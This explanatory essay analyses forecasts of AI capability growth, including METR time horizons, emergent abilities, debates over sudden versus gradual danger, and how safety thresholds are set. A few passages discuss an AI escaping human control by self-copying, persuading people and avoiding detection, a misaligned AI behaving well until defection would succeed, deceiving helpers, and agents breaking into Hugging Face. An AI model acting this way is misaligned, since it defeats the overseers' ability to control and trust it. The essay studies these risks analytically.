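Most benchmark scores are percentages, which mean little to anyone who doesn't know the test. METR instead reports the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs to do them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

METR begins with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a clear success criterion that a program can check. METR then pays professionals, who have about five years' relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful professionals' times, or an estimate if there are no reliable times.

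A model then attempts every task six times, with software that lets it run programs and use tools. Reviewers look for runs in which it got the score by cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. The curve can be written as

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the length of the task, *k* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives exactly one half.

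The time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. If *k* is 1 and the 50% horizon is 16 hours, the model will succeed 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them. It does find that 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates.

A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 16 hours. Agents are usually several times faster at the tasks they can do. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and a model's chances vary from one task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from METR's contractors, who were new to the job. An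 employee who already knows the company's code would need less time.

### From seven months to under four

In March 2025, METR published its first estimate, which was that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), models of that time almost never failed at tasks that take people a few minutes. They seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with single steps.

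In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives the new results. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports the figure from METR's next update, in November.

| Published | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to 2025 | About 7 months |
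| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days (95% interval 107 to 161) |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days |
| November 2026 | Recent frontier models | About 3.6 months |

The table's rows cover different periods and different tasks, so the drop from 7 months to 3.6 doesn't show a steady acceleration. But the doubling time also falls within a single suite, the original 170 tasks, from 196 days over the whole period to 165 days for models since 2023 and 109 days for models since 2024. The November figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days, so it doesn't indicate any further acceleration. The simplest reading is that progress became roughly twice as fast around 2024 and has stayed that way.

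Forecasters who expected the older pace underestimated progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be above 40. The record then was about five hours, held by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Within weeks METR estimated the horizon of Opus 4.6, the next version, at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative. By November, according to Faisal, models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do tasks that take a person about a working week, or around 40 hours, which was the top of the range Cotra had thought likely. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks again by then, but going from five hours to 40 takes three doublings, or about one every four months.

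### Computing a crossing date

If a horizon doubles at a steady rate, its date of arrival at any given level follows from simple arithmetic:

time to crossing = doubling time × log₂(threshold / present level)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come. Going from 16 hours to 160, roughly a working month, takes log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings. That would take 12 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, and 23 months if each takes seven. A threshold four times higher adds two doublings. The table gives the waiting time in months, starting from 16 hours.

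| Threshold | Doublings | At 3.6 months each | At 4.3 months (131 days) | At 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours | 3.3 | 12 | 14 | 23 |
| 640 hours | 5.3 | 19 | 23 | 37 |
| 2,000 hours (about a working year) | 7.0 | 25 | 30 | 49 |

Starting from 40 hours instead of 16 removes 1.3 doublings from every row, or about five months at the fastest pace and nine months at the slowest.

The best argument for the growth premise follows from the formula. People can disagree widely about how hard the dangerous task is and still roughly agree on when models will manage it. If one person thinks the danger begins at 160 hours and another at 2,000, their dates are only 13 months apart at the recent pace. In 2025, METR made the same point about its own measurements, noting that an error of a factor of ten would move the dates by only about two years at the pace it had then measured.

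Errors in the doubling time matter more, because they apply to every remaining doubling. A one-month error moves the projected date for 160 hours by about three months and the date for 2,000 hours by seven. Critics who expect a slowdown dispute the doubling time itself, so the formula can't settle that disagreement.

A slowdown would have to be severe to keep models below a nearby threshold for long. Suppose the time horizon's next doubling, from 16 hours, takes 3.6 months and each later doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The horizon would still reach 160 hours in just under three years. Someone who thinks it will never reach 160 hours needs to argue for a ceiling below that level.

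The threshold is also uncertain. Developers' safety frameworks describe dangers as abilities, such as breaking into a well-defended system or replacing a research staff, and nobody has established how many hours on METR's scale any of these abilities corresponds to. Even people who use the same trend and formula therefore have to guess at the threshold.

### How far to trust the measurements

A test suite saturates when models solve nearly everything in it, and by early 2026 METR's was close to that point. The best models failed so few tasks that a handful of results decided the task length at which the fitted curve crossed 50%. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 hours to 66 hours, a factor of about 12. That range is 3.6 doublings, equivalent to 13 months of progress at the recent pace. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks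 it had.

Statistical choices also matter more when models can complete nearly all the tasks in a suite. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a curve-fitting mistake that METR had recently corrected. The correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older ones.

Longer tasks would fix the saturation, but timing people on them is expensive. Of the 31 long tasks in the January suite, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the human times for the rest. Faisal reports that the human times in the November suite, which has much longer tasks, are also mostly estimates. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's post on the November results, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that measurement is becoming more difficult.

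An outside check suggests that these problems affect the level of the horizons much more than their growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data without treating the human times as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. At the recent pace, a factor of 2.3 shifts a crossing date by a little over four months. The check did not cover the possibility that METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger professionals, which would make the times for those tasks too short compared with the others and could distort the doubling time as well.

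The choice of tasks has a similar effect. When METR changed its task suite in January, its time-horizon estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's idea to a separate benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. It estimates a time horizon of 14.5 hours for GPT-5, about four times METR's figure, and about 38 hours for Opus 4.6, three times METR's. Although these estimates are much longer, its doubling time of 4.8 months is close to METR's 131 days (about 4.3 months) for the same period.

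*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the deeper objection that nobody can say whether AI is improving exponentially without a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. No such scale exists for AI. A small increase in a benchmark score may reflect a large increase in capability, or the other way round.

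In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found a clear example of this in METR's data. Fithian used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rises roughly with the logarithm of task length. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

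This could mean that part of the apparent speed-up after 2023 was an illusion, since the best models were passing through the flat stretch at about that time. It can't explain the growth since then. METR put Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, at 60 minutes and Opus 4.5, released nine months later, at 320 minutes. Both are beyond the flat stretch, and the increase equals one doubling every 3.7 months.

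The lack of a true scale also weakens the growth premise less than one might expect. If a model becomes dangerous once it can complete 160-hour tasks, it reaches that point at the same time whatever scale is used to plot task length. The extrapolation, however, does depend on the scale. A trend that is straight when plotted against the logarithm of task length would be curved on another scale, and there is no guarantee that the straight line will continue. The best support for extrapolating it is that it has predicted well so far.

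### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If the trend were specific to METR's tasks, it should disappear on a measure built from other tasks. The research group Epoch AI maintains such a measure, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time.

The method resembles how examiners compare pupils who sat different exams. It assigns each benchmark a difficulty and each model an ability, choosing the values that best predict the models' scores. A model does well on a benchmark when its ability is far above the benchmark's difficulty. Two models tested on different benchmarks can be compared through other models tested on both, and when one benchmark saturates, harder ones can still distinguish between models. The units are arbitrary, so a ten-point gain doesn't correspond to any number of hours.

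Progress on the index also became about twice as fast in early 2024, which fits METR's data well. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for such a change in four metrics and found it in three. The exception was the WeirdML benchmark, where models have no access to external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on working without tools. It also had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, which is too little to detect a change reliably.

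Anthropic has a comparable index for its own models, called AECI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR estimated progress on the index had become 1.9 times faster since that month, but was uncertain about the cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which limits how well outsiders can check METR's wider conclusions about the company.

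These measures share a weakness, though, so they confirm one another less than it may seem. The three metrics on which Epoch AI found acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have aimed for improvement in those fields, and a computer can check the answers, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. METR's tasks are of the same kind. If progress were much slower where answers are hard to check, all of these measures could fail to show it.

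In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's actual work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index, met the standard that the organisation expects of its employees.

### Work that is hard to check

METR tried to deal with this problem in its November update. Besides longer tasks, it added some that are open-ended and depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use, and the researchers graded the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments.

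The results were much weaker than on programming. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. Models did get better at designing tests. METR had graded them "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and graded newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". But nobody can calculate a doubling time from two verbal grades on a few tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

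Critics who say that time horizons exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary jobs have a point, and METR largely agrees with them. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that people post the chart as though it meant that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers. METR warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and goals that no program can score. Its original paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and its later work found that their results drop substantially when they are scored on the overall quality of their work instead of on automatic tests. METR also found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though starting from very different levels.

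OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures from the company's own research department. Agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Results varied widely, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved checking on a training run but failing at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. The 46% success rate suggests a 50% horizon of around three hours on this work, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks. The gap is nearly four doublings, or a little over a year at the recent pace.

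The gap is wider at higher success rates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google, using tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The METR-based estimates were 33 times longer than the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times longer than at Google, where the horizon on real work was about nine minutes. Naam concludes that the well-known charts are badly misleading about the present and the future.

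His evidence about the present is strong, though it has some limitations. The METR figures in the comparison are estimates based on scores on Epoch AI's index, because METR had not measured those models directly. Some real assignments may also be impossible to complete as described. If more than one in five were impossible, even a perfect model could not reach an 80% success rate at any task length.

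The gap's effect on forecasts depends on whether it stays constant. If horizons on real work were always 33 times shorter, they would grow just as fast and would reach any threshold five doublings later, which is 18 months at the recent pace. This delay would be useful, but it would not refute the argument. Naam says, however, that the gap is growing, and that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If he is right, horizons on real work take longer to double, and using 3.6 months in the formula will give dates that are much too early. Four months of data from one company are not enough to establish the correct doubling time.

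The answer may also differ between dangers. An agent used for hacking gets quick feedback on whether a break-in has worked and can often try again elsewhere, so a 50% success rate may be enough and METR's tasks are a fair model of the work. An agent that directs a research programme may get no sign for months that it chose the wrong question, so the slower and less certain trend on work that needs judgement is probably the better guide to automated research.

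## Can gradual progress produce a sudden danger?

Even if the translation premise is true, higher scores might translate into practical ability slowly for years and then quickly. If so, a smooth chart of test results offers little reassurance, because it could look much the same just before and just after the danger arrives.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes discontinuous progress, in which AI switches to a new and faster way of growing, from progress that is continuous but fast. The best-known possible cause of a discontinuity is AI that improves itself. But fast continuous progress can also produce a sudden danger, for example if people need two years to prepare and have only six months.

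### Horses and chess

Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, illustrates the idea with horses. Steam engines appeared around 1700, and engines improved steadily for the next two centuries while people kept using horses. By Jones's account, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950. That figure may be too high, and cars and tractors replaced the horses, not steam engines. But steady improvement was enough to cause the decline, because engines only had to become a better buy than horses, and most owners reached that point within a few decades of one another.

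Jones's other example is chess, where anyone can check the arithmetic. Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results. If a player's rating is *d* points higher than the opponent's, the player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's underlying strength, and that a player's chance of winning is their share of the two players' combined strength. Equal players each have a 50% chance, and every 400 points multiplies strength by ten. A rating can therefore keep rising indefinitely while the win rate against a fixed opponent flattens out near 100%.

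Jones says that chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year for 40 years, and that a grandmaster who expected to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would have lost 90% ten years later. These figures are inconsistent. Ignoring draws, winning 90% of games requires a lead of 400 × log₁₀(9), or about 382 points, and losing 90% means trailing by as much. The computer would therefore have to gain about 763 points, which takes about 15 years at 50 a year. After ten years the grandmaster would still win about a third of the games. The starting date is also doubtful, since IBM's Deep Blue had already beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, though Deep Blue was a special machine and ordinary programs were weaker.

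The chess example still shows steady progress producing a faster change, but less dramatically. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs took about 49 years to go from human beginner level to better than any human. Against a single grandmaster, most of the change in a program's win rate happens in a much shorter time. If its rating rises by a steady 50 points a year, its win rate rises by about 0.3 percentage points a year when it wins 1% of its games, and by about 7 percentage points a year when the two are evenly matched.

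The change can be much steeper if the outcome depends on many games. A player who wins 40% of games has about a 2% chance of winning most games in a 101-game match, while one who wins 60% has about a 98% chance. The two players are 141 rating points apart, which is less than three years of progress.

A hacker may need only one success. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one. A model can therefore be dangerous while it still fails at nearly every attempt, and a developer that only checks whether the model usually succeeds will notice too late.

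In both cases, the outcome depends on the gap between the two sides. Grandmasters hardly improved while the programs caught up with them, but defenders of computer systems can use better AI too. If defenders gain as many points a year as attackers, the attackers' win rate won't change, even as their models improve.

### One mistake in 32 steps

A smooth improvement can also have an abrupt effect when a task has many steps and a single mistake ruins it. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent, it completes *n* steps with probability *p*^*n*. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves for the length of task that a model completes with probability *s*, which is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps.

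| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 32 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 7 |
| 95% | 19% | 14 |
| 98% | 52% | 34 |
| 99% | 72% | 69 |

An improvement from 90% to 99% looks minor on a test of single steps, but it takes a model from almost always failing the 32-step task to usually succeeding. Once reliability is high, halving the remaining errors roughly doubles the length of task a model can do, so ever smaller gains in per-step reliability can produce steady exponential growth in time horizons.

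Real models depart from this formula in both directions. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first turn right. But when the models answered without first writing out any reasoning, even the best one made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because models were more likely to make new mistakes when their context included their own earlier ones.

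Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. The ordinary version of DeepSeek could not complete four steps in a single turn, while the reasoning version completed more than 100. This was the kind of jump people worry about, but it came from a change in method, not from a slight rise in reliability.

The paper *h1* (2025) reports a similar gap between short and long tasks in school mathematics. A model trained only on single problems solved about 87% of them. The formula predicts a 57% success rate on chains of four linked problems, but the model solved only about 7%. Training on longer chains helped. An ability may therefore lag behind scores on short tasks until developers train for it directly, and then catch up quickly.

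Models that correct their own mistakes do better than the formula predicts. Suppose a model gets 95% of steps right on the first try and learns to catch and fix 80% of its errors. Its effective reliability rises to 99% per step, and its chance of completing the 32-step task rises from 19% to 72%, even though its first-try accuracy hasn't changed.

Such changes have probably mattered more than scale. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that, under one well-known scaling law, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. Compute is growing fourfold a year, so that increase would take more than three years, but METR's time horizons have been doubling every few months.

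### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Wei and colleagues reported that language models had "emergent abilities", such as multi-step reasoning. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the claim is that models do no better than chance on a task until they reach a certain scale, and much better beyond it. If dangerous abilities behaved like this, a developer could not rule them out in its next model by studying the last one.

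Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps came from the choice of metric. Many tests gave credit only for fully correct answers. Suppose an answer has ten parts and a model's chance of getting each one right rises from 70% to 80% to 90%. Its chance of a perfect answer rises from 3% to 11% to 35%. The gains per part are equal, but the test score rises by 8 points and then by 24. When Schaeffer and colleagues used measures that gave partial credit, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

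The arithmetic is the same as in the 32-step task, so the reply is less reassuring than it sounds. If a partly correct attempt also achieves nothing in practice, the jump in practical ability is real. A cyberattack with one essential step wrong usually fails, just as a nearly correct answer gets no marks. But the reply does offer some hope of a warning, because if the chance of getting each part right rises smoothly, testers can track it and predict when whole answers will start to be correct.

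Later work suggests that metrics explain some of the jumps but not all of them, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how models work internally. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), found that some abilities appear once a model's pretraining loss (its error in predicting text) falls below a tipping point, and that this point remains when continuous metrics are used. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes on several continuous measures at once.

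Critics also object to the statistics of Schaeffer and colleagues, who counted an ability as emergent only if the total rise in score across models was at least 100 times the median rise from one model to the next. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have a ratio of only 8.5, though most people would call the last step a jump.

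In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue that both camps missed the role of luck. Developers start training from random settings, and usually train just one model of each size. Zhao and colleagues trained small models hundreds of times on tasks such as addition, changing only the random starting point. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, so that in addition, some models could add numbers longer than any they had trained on and others mostly failed. Although each model either had the skill or lacked it, the share of successful models rose fairly smoothly with size.

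They found the same split in a larger model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, after resetting its upper layers in 80 different ways and training it further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most versions could not even answer in the right format. At 10% they split into two groups, and at 20% or more all of them succeeded. The split also appeared in a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause it.

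*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same randomness during training. The study covered ten training runs at each of five model sizes and tested skills such as continuing a repeated sequence. A skill appeared abruptly, at a different point in each run, and some of the smaller models never acquired it. Larger models acquired it earlier on average. The jump coincided with the model learning which earlier words to attend to. Copying those attention patterns into a version saved before the jump was enough to make the skill appear early.

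Suppose the chance that a model learns some dangerous skill rises from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% over five generations. Averaged over many training runs, the increase would be smooth. But a developer that trains one model per generation might see two failures and then three successes, and will not know how likely the first success was.

These experiments used models far smaller than today's best and tested skills far narrower than hacking. Barez and colleagues also cite work in which most abilities emerged at similar stages from one run to the next. The randomness may well matter less for a broad ability that draws on thousands of small skills, because good luck with one skill would tend to offset bad luck with another.

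### Apes, people and missing pieces

A broad ability might still arrive abruptly if intelligence has thresholds. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it has at least one, citing the difference between people and chimpanzees. A human brain is three or four times larger than a chimpanzee's but has the same main parts, with no extra module for engineering. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet people have travelled to the moon and chimpanzees can't do anything comparable. Nobody knows which change made the difference, so nobody can tell how close AI is to a similar change.

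*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* replies that evolution selected for survival and reproduction and favoured intelligence only intermittently, so large, easy gains in intelligence may have been available when it did. AI developers, by contrast, have been trying to make their systems more capable all along, and have probably taken most of the easy gains as they came within reach.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that language and science, which transformed human life, may not be thresholds for AI, since AI systems had some knowledge of both from the start. They also mention that the GPT models grew about a thousandfold in four years, if an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is right. That equals five successive fourfold increases, each about as large as the step from a chimpanzee's brain to a human's. The models improved a great deal, but none of those increases opened a gap like the one between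 chimpanzees and people. The comparison with apes is a good reason not to assume that progress will stay smooth, but it is a single case with an unknown cause, so it can't show where the next break will be.

A sharp break can also happen without a threshold in intelligence, because a dangerous project may need several abilities together. An AI system trying to escape human control, for example, might have to copy itself to other computers, earn money, persuade people to help and avoid detection. If it has a 95% chance of managing each of three such tasks but only a 5% chance of managing the fourth, its chance of managing all four is about 4%. If progress on the fourth task raises that chance to 95% as well, the chance of managing all four rises to 81%. The longer the missing ability takes to develop, the more the others will have improved by then.

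This argument holds only if every ability is necessary and nothing else can substitute for a missing one. The second condition is false for many dangers, because people can do the parts the AI cannot.

### People fill the gaps

The debates between Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano produced a general argument for expecting gradual effects. If some kind of work consists of 100 tasks, AI might do five at first while people do the other 95. Later, AI might do 15 and people 85. The work goes faster as AI takes over more of it, but AI doesn't suddenly replace people at any point.

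The same reasoning applies to misuse. A criminal who can already do most of a break-in needs a model only for the rest. Attacks that AI helps with should therefore come before attacks that AI carries out alone, and society should see smaller harms before larger ones.

But the argument for smooth progress is weaker for the last stages of automation than for the first. Suppose that the 100 tasks must be done in order, and that each takes people the same amount of time and AI a hundredth of that. With AI doing five tasks, the work goes 1.05 times as fast as it would with people doing everything. It goes about twice as fast with AI doing 50 tasks, 9 times as fast with 90, 50 times with 99, and 100 times with all 100. Automating the last task doubles the speed because that task was taking about half of the total time.

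Gap-filling also fails when the people involved don't want to help. A misaligned system that lacks an ability it needs can't simply ask its developer to supply it, though it might deceive or pay someone. The argument is therefore stronger for misuse than for misalignment.

Christiano also argues from the history of technology that when many people are competing in a field, somebody usually builds a slightly worse version of a thing before anyone builds the good version. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives guns as an example. Early guns were worse than crossbows, later ones had some advantages and some drawbacks, and muskets and rifles came later still. Powered flight arrived much more abruptly, but few people were working on it. Nuclear weapons also arrived abruptly, despite an enormous effort, because a chain reaction doesn't occur at all until several breakthroughs are in place.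 AI gets far more money and attention than flight did in 1900, so a sharp break in its progress would have to come from something like the threshold for a chain reaction.

A steady trend can still include sudden jumps. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the best program's rating rose steadily between 1984 and 2018, except for a jump of about four years' progress in 2008, when the rating list added better software and better hardware at the same time. At 50 points a year, the jump was about 200 points, enough to reduce a previously equal opponent's expected score from 50% to 24%.

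Christiano predicted that the performance of AI systems would grow fairly continuously, but said that this was not a prediction that risk would emerge gradually. He also gave about a 30% probability to a fast takeoff, in which the world economy doubles within a year without first doubling over four years.

### MacAskill's objection

The philosopher William MacAskill made the best-known recent case for gradualism when he criticised Yudkowsky and Soares's book. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes him as saying that sudden, large leaps in intelligence now look unlikely, because models have been improving step by step. ("Foom" is slang for an explosive burst of self-improvement.) He complains that the book skips the crucial period between current models and strong superintelligence, when people could use huge amounts of AI labour to make the next generation of models safe and would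 learn much more about what the first superintelligent systems will be like. He would ask whether people can align something slightly weaker than general human-level AI, then whether people and that AI can align the next system, and so on, rather than whether people can align a superintelligence.

The record of gradual progress can't settle whether danger could arrive suddenly, since win rates and success on long tasks can change abruptly while scores rise smoothly. But MacAskill's objection doesn't depend on that record alone. It mainly requires that people have enough time between generations of AI to learn something useful, and that what they learn still applies to the stronger system. He accepts that the time may be short, and expects AI to go from automating AI research to superintelligence in "months or years".

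Defenders of the book answer with a thought experiment in which a ruler feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. The army grows gradually, but one day it is large enough for the general to seize power, and his good behaviour until then is weak evidence of what he will do next. A misaligned AI might likewise behave well until misbehaving would succeed, so its behaviour could change suddenly even though its abilities had grown gradually.

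The story assumes that the general wants power. Whether AI systems will have such aims is a separate dispute that capability trends can't settle. But if a system does have them, MacAskill's chain has a weak point, because each generation's good behaviour would look like proof that the previous round of alignment work had succeeded. Christiano, whom MacAskill quotes approvingly, agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn something from experiments and failures before it.

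### What people would see beforehand

Gradualists expect smaller versions of a danger to come first. Before an AI system can carry out a catastrophic cyberattack by itself, there should be many lesser attacks carried out by people and AI together. Before a system makes a serious attempt to seize control, there should be clumsy attempts that fail. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face fit this expectation well. Yudkowsky and Soares don't rule out such incidents, though, so the break-in doesn't refute their view. The two sides disagree more about what happens next. If a sharp break is coming, people may learn little from the early incidents about how close it is or how the systems beyond it will behave.

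Without a sharp break, the amount of warning is easier to calculate. The table shows how long a success rate takes to rise in three cases. The first is chess, with a rating that rises by 50 points a year. The other two involve a task of fixed length and a model whose time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. In the second case, every step has the same chance of error, and in the third, success follows METR's curve with *k* = 1.

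| Rise in success rate | Chess | Long task, constant error rate | Long task, METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 8.3 years | 3.6 months | 12.5 months |
| 10% to 50% | 7.6 years | 6.2 months | 11.4 months |
| 50% to 90% | 7.6 years | 9.8 months | 11.4 months |

A developer that raises the alarm when a model succeeds 10% of the time therefore has between six months and a year before a model succeeds half the time. If it releases a new model every three months, it will release two to four models in that period. This is a real warning, but it leaves little time to pass a law or replace the software in a hospital.

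The warning time can easily be shorter in practice, because testers may see no successes from a model that has already passed the alarm point. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt at a task has a better than even chance of failing all six of METR's attempts.

Developers can restrict their best models, which may give defenders some extra time to prepare for misuse. Fogelson and colleagues observe that cheaper open-weight models have often matched expensive ones in less than a year. They also argue that, for some dangerous abilities, much of the harm depends on whether a model crosses a fixed level. In those cases a developer's lead only delays the harm, and defenders have to be ready by the time cheaper models reach that level.

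Researchers are also looking for signs that a model is developing a skill before it first succeeds at using it. Barez and colleagues describe cases in which the internal mechanisms for a skill formed before the skill appeared in a model's behaviour. However, nearly all of this evidence comes from researchers who already knew which skill had appeared and searched earlier saved versions of the model for its beginnings. To detect a dangerous ability in advance, they would have to find the signs without knowing what they were looking for.

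Another method is to train small models further on a task, which brings the ability out earlier, and to extrapolate from how much extra training they need. The survey describes work by Snell and colleagues in which this method predicted whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. Frontier developers have been increasing their compute about fourfold a year, so the method could give roughly a year's notice of an ability that testers already know to look for.

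## How is a danger threshold set, and how is a crossing judged?

A warning that AI is close to a dangerous level is useful only if people have some idea where that level is. The threshold premise assumes that they do. How well they can locate the level depends on what developers choose to measure.

### Four kinds of threshold

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) is a briefing from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It describes four things a developer can set a limit on, and the table gives an invented example of each.

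| Kind of threshold | Invented example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Look closely at any model trained with more than a set number of calculations | Better methods, which get more ability from the same computing power |
| Capability | Add safeguards once a model can break into a well-defended company network | Who can use the model, and how well potential victims can protect themselves |
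| Outcome | Don't release a model that would enable a criminal gang to shut down a hospital | Disasters for which nobody wrote a scenario |
| Risk | Keep the yearly chance of an AI-enabled attack that kills 1,000 people below 1 in 100,000 | Little in principle, but nobody can yet estimate the chance reliably |

Limits on computing power are the easiest to apply, because a developer knows how much it is using before it has a finished model to test. But a model's size doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous it is, so the Forum recommends using these limits only to identify models that need a closer look.

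Risk thresholds deal directly with harm. Aviation regulators use them, and can set an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records of how aircraft fail. AI developers have no such records. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts don't agree on the best way to model AI risks, although the European Union, in its Code of Practice, asks developers to use the "state of the art". The methods of the nuclear and aerospace industries depend on engineers being able to list in advance the ways a system might fail, which nobody can do for a model that people use for almost anything.

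Most developers set their thresholds by capability, which is easier to measure than risk and more closely tied to harm than computing power is. Meta instead writes scenarios in which somebody uses a model to cause a disaster, then tests whether its model could make them possible.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), developers typically first ask whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm if they released it without further safeguards. If so, they ask whether the safeguards they plan to add would make it safe enough to release or train further. This "if-then" approach lets developers put off expensive safeguards until a model needs them, but it works only if they notice when a model does.

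### Estimating the harm

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to put different companies' thresholds on one scale by estimating the harm that each implies. For any kind of attack, the expected harm per year is

*N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the average harm when one does. To find how much harm AI adds, they calculate this figure with AI and subtract the same figure without it.

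Suppose, to use invented numbers, that criminals without AI make 1,000 attempts a year, that 1% succeed, and that each success costs $10 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 2,000 and the success rate to 2%, the expected harm is $400 million, so AI adds $300 million. Doubling only the attempts would have added $100 million, and so would doubling only the success rate. The remaining $100 million arises because the extra attempts also succeed more often.

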